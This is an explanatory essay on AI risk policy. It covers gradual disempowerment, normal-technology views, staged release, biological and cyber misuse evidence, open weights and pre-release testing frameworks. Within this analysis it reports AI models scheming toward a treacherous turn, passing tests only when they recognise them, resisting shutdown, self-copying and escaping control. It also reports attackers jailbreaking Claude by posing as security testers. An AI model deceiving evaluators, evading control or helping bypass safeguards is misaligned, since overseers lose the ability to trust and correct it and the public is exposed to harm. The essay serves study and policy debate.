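Christiano assumed that AI would spread fairly widely before it became overwhelming. If progress were fast enough, he wrote in 2019, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI lab rather than across the world. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi reported that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn about how fast AI was advancing. By Christiano's reasoning, faster progress makes the problems more likely to arise inside a lab.

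### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the first route in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in a form that relies much less on scheming machines. They argued that steady improvement in AI could permanently strip humanity of control, even without a jump in ability or a coordinated grab for power. David Krueger, one of the paper's six authors, had complained that "accident" and "misuse" both miss structural causes.

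"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees it. This is partly because people influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people. Coffee drinkers get coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to earn a living, and the drinkers have money to pay for it mainly because they can do useful work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national income has gone to labour.

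The third premise is that both kinds of influence weaken once machines replace human labour and thought. Strikers have little leverage if their employer can operate without them, and a government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The fourth is that AI systems would be better at pursuing whatever harmful outcomes the economy already rewards. The fifth is that damage in one area spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to shape laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more workers.

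In the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become unable to control resources or influence events. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on shares or state payments while their part in economic decisions shrinks to almost nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or even food, because AI-run businesses use the same resources more profitably.

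This outcome can happen without anyone choosing it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't. AI workers can be copied, don't need sleep and aren't covered by minimum wage rules. The expectation of automation also gives students and employers less reason to invest in skills that a machine may soon have.

One objection to the argument is that past automation did not make human labour worthless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect people to keep moving to new tasks as the old ones become cheap. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow jobs such as weaving, whereas AI could compete at almost any mental task, including the new ones. The third premise can be checked, because labour's share of income should begin a long fall if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

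*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by this and several other gradual scenarios, that technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while humans lose their hold on society. This is a real gap in the scenarios, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids, investors and political support, and serious social breakdown or a popular revolt could interrupt any of them. The objection is weaker against relative disempowerment, in which the economy keeps growing and most people see no reason to revolt.

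If people still own the companies and their AI systems faithfully carry out instructions, it also isn't obvious why the owners would lose control, though everyone else might. Christiano's answer is that the systems manipulate their owners, but then the systems are misaligned. The other answer is that competition forces each owner to hand over decisions to AI or go out of business. Competition can do a lot of damage, but governments have often restrained it, so the weakest step in the argument is the claim that they would fail to restrain it everywhere and permanently.

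Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people have lost and find ways to protect it. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system obey its designer would not be enough. The idea has since spread well beyond specialists. In October 2026, CBS News ran a report on it headlined *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

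### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about institutions but doubt that the harm will end in catastrophe. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, they describe AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They think gradual social harms such as inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

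They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products, and adopting them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

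Organizations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be cautious, and regulators often require caution.

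So most safety work belongs where people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did better than its rivals, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They therefore favour rules for each sector, with standards, inspections, certification and legal liability. They admit that this approach has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a given harm. Harm from gradual disempowerment would probably also be hard to trace to a particular product.

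They object to policies built on superintelligence partly because they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero. They argue that organisations test a system on small jobs before trusting it with big ones, so a robot that robbed a shop because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly would never get to run a factory. They call the deception behind a treacherous turn an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect such deception by inspecting a system's internals and using other AI.

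They also think the usual remedies could do more harm than good. Licences to build powerful AI and bans on openly published models would concentrate the technology in a few companies. If everyone relied on one model, a single flaw could affect them all, just as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They consider estimates of catastrophic risk too weak to justify restricting people's freedom, because the estimates differ by orders of magnitude for lack of similar past events to base them on. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that they oppose only the more aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

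Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to take a shock and recover, instead of restriction. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading. Similar measures for AI include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger computer security and support for a free press. Most of these would help whichever view of the future is right. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one of their proposals, wider access to powerful models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong about it.

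### The fastest adopters

The best reply came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group argued that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, individual doctors turned to chatbots, and 76% of the doctors in one study had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. This shows that AI can bypass slow institutions, although asking AI for a second opinion is very different from letting it decide.

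Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. This distinction is harder to maintain for AI companies themselves, because a developer that uses its own model for research is already deploying it. The developer has expert staff, few regulations to satisfy and no customers to persuade, so it avoids most of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital. If the model speeds up AI research, its abilities could change a great deal before the rest of the economy has adopted anything.

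The AI Futures Project also doubted that monitoring and ordinary security would hold against a much more capable opponent. A good password stops a common criminal but not a determined intelligence agency, so spy services worry about the loyalty of their own agents as well as their locks. The project compared dismissing speculative risks to early March 2020, when some people dismissed a pandemic because the forecasts rested on unproven assumptions. Uncertainty about a danger is not evidence that it is absent, but it also doesn't show that any particular ban would work, so this argument answers only half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

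They have since become more explicit about the exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said in July that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. After a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offered a middle ground between security experts and the AI safety community in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research group that will measure progress towards self-improvement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In the group's first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. Kapoor and Narayanan still want resilience at the centre of policy, with alignment as one defence among many.

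### Release in small steps

If AI improves gradually, a developer can learn about the next model's faults from the current one. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment": release a system, see what goes wrong while the damage is small, fix it, and release a slightly stronger one. Society also gets time to adjust. (There is a separate argument that early release keeps companies from developing AI in secret.)

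OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* ties the policy to a change in how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI once pictured AGI as a sudden leap. On that view, existing systems were mainly a chance to practise caution, which OpenAI says is why it held back GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019 over fears of malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

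Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that the post tilts OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The history supports him in one respect, because OpenAI was already using a form of iterative deployment, and starting cautiously, when it released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, each version larger than the last.

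Releasing systems in small steps is a good way to expose faults that show up quickly, such as a chatbot that insults customers or a safeguard that users easily get around. It helps less with Christiano's second route, because a system preparing a treacherous turn would pass every early stage. He also warned that fixing small failures promptly might keep people from ever seeing a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act. In gradual disempowerment, each release could go smoothly, since the harm comes from how many jobs and decisions people hand over.

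OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might limit these to trusted users or release only the tools they produce. By July 2026 it was also limiting access before any release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by its own staff revealed failures its tests had missed, and that the company then paused access and added safeguards.

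## Misuse by outside users

Releasing a model in small steps helps a developer find its faults, but it also gives the model to people who want to do harm with it. A model can carry out a harmful request without malfunctioning. Researchers who see misuse as the main danger therefore care most about who can use a model, what it lets them do, and whether anyone can stop them.

### From fake news to biological weapons

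*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the first broad survey of this danger and followed a workshop in Oxford. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" two years earlier. It covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and it left out accidents and competitive races.

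Much of the researchers' argument about misuse is that AI makes attacks cheaper. A thief who wants to steal passwords by email can send a generic message to a million people for almost nothing, but few of them will fall for it. A message that seems to come from a colleague works much better, but somebody has to research the victim and write it. If AI does that work, more people can afford the better attack, and they can aim it at victims who were not previously worth the effort.

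In one of the survey's invented scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a hidden bomb into a ministry, works alongside the building's own robots, and detonates the bomb when it recognises the finance minister. The robot does what its owner wants, unlike the one in "Concrete Problems", which broke a vase because its designers had left something out of its objective.

Brundage and colleagues asked researchers to reconsider their habit of publishing everything. They suggested assessing risks before publication, sharing some results only with trusted organisations, and offering "central access", in which customers use a model through its owner's service without getting a copy. They also warned against citing the risk of misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive is commercial.

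OpenAI tried some of these ideas a year later with GPT-2, its text generator. *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse. Three people who wrote the 2018 survey, including Amodei, also worked on this announcement. GPT-2 was a modest threat by later standards. Even on familiar subjects it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

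OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, during which it shared the larger versions with four research partners and watched online forums for signs of abuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that some people had talked about misusing the model but understood little about the technology and did not seem to be building anything. They thought press coverage had prompted the talk, which had declined by May. They admitted that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

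The partners' results were mixed. According to OpenAI, a terrorism research centre showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But in a Cornell University survey, people rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so holding back the largest model seemed to gain little. By then a group of students had published a similar model. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought such copies had made holding GPT-2 back pointless, while others praised OpenAI for starting a discussion about norms.

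By 2023 the main worry had moved from fake news to biology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class at MIT in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, outlined how to make them from synthetic DNA, and offered ways to get around suppliers' checks and make up for missing skills. The class did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, and nobody tried to make anything, so the exercise showed that chatbots would discuss the subject but not that they made an attack easier.

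*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguished two dangers that people had tended to conflate: language models could make existing knowledge available to more people, and specialised biological design tools could help experts make biological agents worse than those that already exist. Public debate since then has mostly been about beginners using language models.

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned the United States Senate that AI could be misused to make biological weapons (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said six months of work with biosecurity experts had shown that models could fill in some of the difficult steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He added that they might fill in all of them within two to three years if progress continued. He gave only a coarse summary of the work in public, so outsiders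 could not check it.

Amodei wanted senators to concentrate on misuse because he thought the risk of AI escaping human control, though serious, was too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly. Working on nearer risks, he said, would "serve as practice". Misuse therefore became prominent partly because governments already knew how to think about it, and not only because researchers had decided it was the largest danger.

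### Who wants to, and who can?

According to the argument about misuse, many people want to do serious harm, but most of them lack the skill. A capable model can supply that skill, and the safeguards on models the public can use sometimes fail.

Nobody knows how many people would start an epidemic if they could, and Anthropic lists the number of potential attackers among its uncertainties. The few past attackers include the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin before killing more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The argument about biology doesn't depend on there being many attackers, though, because a single attacker could kill an enormous number of people with a disease that spreads.

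Aum's biological attacks failed even though it had money and trained scientists, which suggests that lack of skill does hold attackers back. Other obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police, also hold them back, and a chatbot is less help with those.

Researchers of misuse have most often studied whether models give users the skill they need. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. In the same month OpenAI published an experiment in which 100 people took part. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The models in both studies are long obsolete, and the studies tested only what people could write down.

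Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, repeated the comparison with models from 2025 and found a much bigger effect. They gave biology problems to 57 beginners, some with language models and some with only the internet, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Beginners with models were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which experts' scores were available, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models.

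All of this took place on a computer, but making a virus also requires steady hands, clean technique and the ability to tell when cells look unhealthy.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested those skills in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a working laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

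The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main test was whether someone could complete the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

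Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without. That difference just missed statistical significance. The models helped less with assembling DNA, because they often recommended the wrong sequences and ingredients. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

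The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with models also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

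The result is still the best public evidence on the question, and it counts against the boldest warnings of 2023. The trial took place just as the two to three years Amodei had given were beginning to run out, and the models were not filling in all the missing pieces for beginners. The result is weaker evidence about people with more training, or about later models, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

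### Why Anthropic tightened its safeguards

Before any of these results came out, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections. Its frontier safety policy requires such protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced in May that the company was applying them for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

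Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was that dangerous, though it had not concluded that it was. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. The company also wanted practice with the safeguards before it definitely needed them. Its decision is only weak evidence that the model was unsafe, since it reflects how hard it is to prove a model safe. The laboratory trial began a month later and included Opus 4. The trial's modest result suggests that the caution may have been unnecessary in the case of beginners working in a laboratory.

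Before ASL-3, Anthropic mainly relied on training its models to refuse dangerous requests. The ASL-3 protections added separate AI models that check each question and answer in real time and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic trained these filters on artificial examples of forbidden and permitted conversations. They mainly target "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get a model to answer one dangerous question after another. The filters are not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve gas sarin.

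Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it aims to fix serious ones within days or weeks. The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic says it uses more than 100 security measures, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the system. The company designed these measures to stop criminals and terrorists, but did not promise they would stop a determined government.

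No safeguard of this kind is perfect, and testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks even against Anthropic's filters. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used models from several companies, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That finding supports the last step of the argument, but the participants were answering test questions. A real attacker would need reliable answers over weeks, without anyone noticing the pattern.

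### The turn to hacking

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it had no formal threshold for hacking ability and judged that its models were not catastrophically dangerous in that area. Less than a year later, the company withheld a model from the public because of its hacking ability.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

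Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. It expected that to happen soon. (Whether the restriction was worth its cost is a separate question.)

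The argument about misuse is stronger for hacking than for biology. Many people want to break into computers, and Anthropic puts the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. An attacker also needs no laboratory, because a model that can write a working attack can often run it too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

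Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating what Mythos could do. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and separated two abilities that the debate had often treated as one. A hacker must first find a flaw, then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.

Epoch combined about 15 tests of exploit writing into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a significant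 improvement on multi-stage simulated attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, including by several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's main advantage might be that it judges better which flaws are serious and raises fewer false alarms, which saves experts' time. Epoch concluded that the danger was not just hype, and that wide release would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster.

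Press reports from May suggest that users' skill still mattered. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that early users needed experienced people to direct the models and check their work. But a source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos could find more than earlier models could, even when given less detailed instructions. If so, a less skilled attacker could do more with Mythos than with earlier models, even if experts still got the best results.

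### Keeping models from the wrong people

Companies have controlled access to their models because they fear misuse. Staged release, as with GPT-2, works only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. Most leading companies have since preferred the central access that Brundage and colleagues described. OpenAI adopted it for GPT-3 in 2020, selling use of the model through its own service and keeping the weights. This lets a company watch for suspicious patterns of use, improve its filters and cut off customers who break the rules.

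Refusals and filters work less well when the same knowledge is useful for both attack and defence, since a security engineer and an attacker may ask the same question about the same flaw. Companies have therefore begun to check who is asking. Under ASL-3, Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its biology filters, and in October 2026 it set up three levels of access for security professionals who want its models with fewer restrictions on hacking. These exemptions help defenders without lifting restrictions for everyone, but they leave a private company to decide who counts as a defender.

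Amodei also asked the Senate to require safety tests before a model's release and secure storage of its weights. These measures are all based on the assumption that the danger begins when an outsider gets hold of the model, and they do little about an employee who misuses it.

### The dispute over open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights loses every control it had through its own service. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, as a thief could with a stolen copy, and the developer can't take it back. Weights can also become public unintentionally. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the weights leaked after 12 days.

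Supporters of open models reply that the risk should be compared with what an attacker could already do using search engines, textbooks and other models. Many early warnings, including the MIT class, lacked that comparison. The laboratory trial included it and was run with the companies' safety filters switched off, so it came fairly close to testing how much an open model of that quality would help a beginner. Its modest result helps the supporters' case. The United States government took a similar view of the evidence in July 2024, when its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

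Supporters of open models also argue that openness helps defenders. Independent researchers can study a model's weights, and a small organisation can run the model on its own computers without anyone's permission. Epoch AI notes a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, but if the claim holds, many defenders could search in parallel without waiting for a company to give them access. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about relying on a few companies also supports openness.

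In 2025 researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute removed material on dangerous biology from a model's training data, and found that this made the model much harder to retrain for misuse. The model could still use such information if someone supplied it. The method is also less suited to preventing hacking, because hacking skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

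The best argument for caution is that a company can't undo the mistake of publishing its weights, whereas if it wrongly keeps them private it can still publish them later. That is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing it, and to hold back one that writes exploits as well as Mythos does until defenders have had time to prepare. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because a company controls only its own weights and a rival may publish an equally capable model.

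## Public release as the point of control

In 2023 and 2024 many researchers and officials agreed that developers should test each new model for dangerous abilities and decide whether it is safe enough before releasing it, because a release might be impossible to undo. Public release became the main checkpoint in AI safety policy, though several of the founding documents also dealt with training, the storage of weights, or use by the developer's own staff.

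### Two papers from 2023

Training that makes a model more useful in general can also make it good at deception, hacking or designing weapons, even if no one intended it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers and regulators need tests that look for such abilities directly. They used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper's 21 authors included Paul Christiano, Allan Dafoe and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

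"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by breaking into networks, manipulating people or copying itself onto other computers. An alignment evaluation checks whether the model would do so, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it was misaligned. A developer could release such a model only with very strong safeguards and very strong evidence that it would behave as intended.

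Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be harder to build than tests of ability. Testers can show that a model is able to write a working attack by getting it to do so once, but they can't prove from any number of good answers that it would behave well if it had a real chance to gain power. A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. This helps explain why later policies mostly set thresholds for abilities.

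Shevlane and colleagues considered release important because it brings "a large increase in the model's exposure to the external world". They pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars depend on ways of assessing new products. They wanted outside auditors to examine models, suggested that regulators could set a minimum testing period before release, and advised developers not to promise investors a launch date.

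But they also wanted checks well before release. Developers would test smaller models before training a large one, test again during training, and pause if the results were bad enough. Even a coding assistant used only by the developer's own researchers "could require pre-deployment evaluation", since it might insert hidden flaws into their code. They gave that idea one sentence in their section on deployment.

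Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which shared seven authors with the earlier paper, used the same argument to make a case for legal regulation. The paper used "frontier AI" to mean general models capable enough that they might endanger public safety.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that such models differ from most other software in ways that make it risky to wait for harm before acting. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and users keep discovering new ones after release. For example, people found that a language model solves problems much better if they ask it to reason step by step. Safeguards on a released model can fail. Abilities also spread quickly, because training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars while running a finished one cost very little. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model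 with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on public websites.

By the time a regulator learns that a released model is dangerous, criminals may already have it. Anderljung and colleagues thought this was a weakness of rules that apply only in particular sectors, the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor would later favour. A health regulator can enforce such rules on hospitals but not on terrorists.

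They sketched how test results might determine what a developer could do:

- A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no special restrictions.
- An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new ideas, might go out under close watch for a year or so.
- One that could help design vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards such as identity checks on users.
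- One that could design a new pandemic germ and order its manufacture should stay unreleased, and its developer should consider deleting it.

To enforce decisions like these, a government could require a licence to release a frontier model, much as a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. Before a model's release, thieves can steal it and companies use it internally, "blurring the distinction between development and deployment in practice". Some developers might keep a model to themselves and sell only the inventions they make with it. A second licence could therefore cover development. American law already does something similar for experimental aircraft and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

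Some AI safety researchers thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and they warned that hasty rules might burden safety research and strengthen the largest companies. They wanted governments to begin with standards and better information about what developers were doing.

Both papers acknowledged that tests before release can miss a lot. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei as saying that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. They proposed repeating a light version of the tests about every three months after release and keeping the ability to withdraw the model. Shevlane and colleagues worried about false confidence. If developers train models until they pass, the models may simply become good at passing, a problem the paper compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. METR later made the more basic criticism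 that a test just before release comes too late for anything that goes wrong earlier.

### What event creates a duty?

The policies of the next year or so all mention tests and dangerous abilities, but they differ in what triggers a developer's obligations.

On July 21, 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which are listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register on November 1, 2023, introduced mandatory reporting. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have gone further, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The EU AI Act had become law a month earlier.

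The other three were the leading laboratories' first frontier safety policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The companies wrote these rules themselves and could change them, and have since done so.

| Document | What triggers a duty | Decisive words | Reach beyond release |
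|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The coming release of a model stronger than the existing frontier | Testing "before their release" | Security for unreleased weights |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A warning sign in tests during or after training | "pause training" | Theft, escape, and use by its own staff |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developing a very large model, or intending to | "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" | Training plans, weights and test results |
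| OpenAI, December 2023 | A measured or forecast risk level | "deployed"; "developed further" | Further training, and security |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Test results showing that a model is nearing a dangerous ability | "deployment or development" | Further training, security, some internal use |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Starting to train; later, using or releasing the model | "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" | Internal use for ordinary work |
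| EU AI Act, 2024 | Making a model available in the EU | "placing on the market" | Early notice of very large models |

The White House commitments come closest to a pure release rule. The think tank CNAS (2023) quotes the central promise as "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The promise applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could keep it and still release an untested model that only matched the best. But the companies also promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to TAG Alliances' *White House Announces Voluntary Commitments from AI Companies*, and that duty starts before release.

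The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before something is "placed on the market", a term from European product law that means making it available in the EU for the first time. A developer must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 training operations, which can happen before training ends. Once the most capable models are on the market, their providers must also assess risks that arise from development. An explanatory recital excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

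Executive Order 14110 tied its reporting duties to training rather than release. Companies had to report to the government if they were developing, or showed an intention to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe "any ongoing or planned activities related to training", say who held the weights and how they were protected, and hand over the results of safety tests. Officials could therefore learn about a model well before its launch, but the reporting duties gave them no power to stop it.

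#### Tests during training

The three laboratories tied their duties to what a model could do. Each planned to run tests as "effective compute" grew, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. OpenAI said it would test whenever this more than doubled, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training.

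Anthropic set its warning signs to appear at about one sixth of the effective compute that would make a model dangerous enough to need the next level of protection. A model that just missed the warning at one test would have reached about two thirds of that compute by the next. If a warning appeared before the necessary security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. This plan depends on the tests detecting the dangerous ability, and Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

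OpenAI set separate risk limits for deploying a model and for continuing to develop it. It rated each model's risk from "low" to "critical" in four areas, taking safeguards into account. A model rated "high" could be "developed further" but not deployed, while development of a "critical" model had to stop, apart from work to make it safer. One kind of "high" model could do open-ended research tasks on a company's own systems, and OpenAI expected such a model to give "an immediate speedup for AI research". Whether OpenAI's researchers could use a "high" model depended on what counted as deployment.

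#### Use inside the company

Anthropic's first policy was the most explicit of the three about internal use. It separated deployment risks, which come from using a model, from containment risks, which come from "merely possessing" one. Deployment risks included misuse by the company's own staff, and containment risks included a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". For models at ASL-3, a level Anthropic first applied in 2025, the safeguards on use covered outputs produced "externally or internally". Anthropic promised to keep records of internal use for at least 30 days and to monitor them for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions".

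Google DeepMind included "automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments" at one of its higher levels of protection. It had not yet decided which dangerous abilities would require which level, so the levels were closer to options than commitments.

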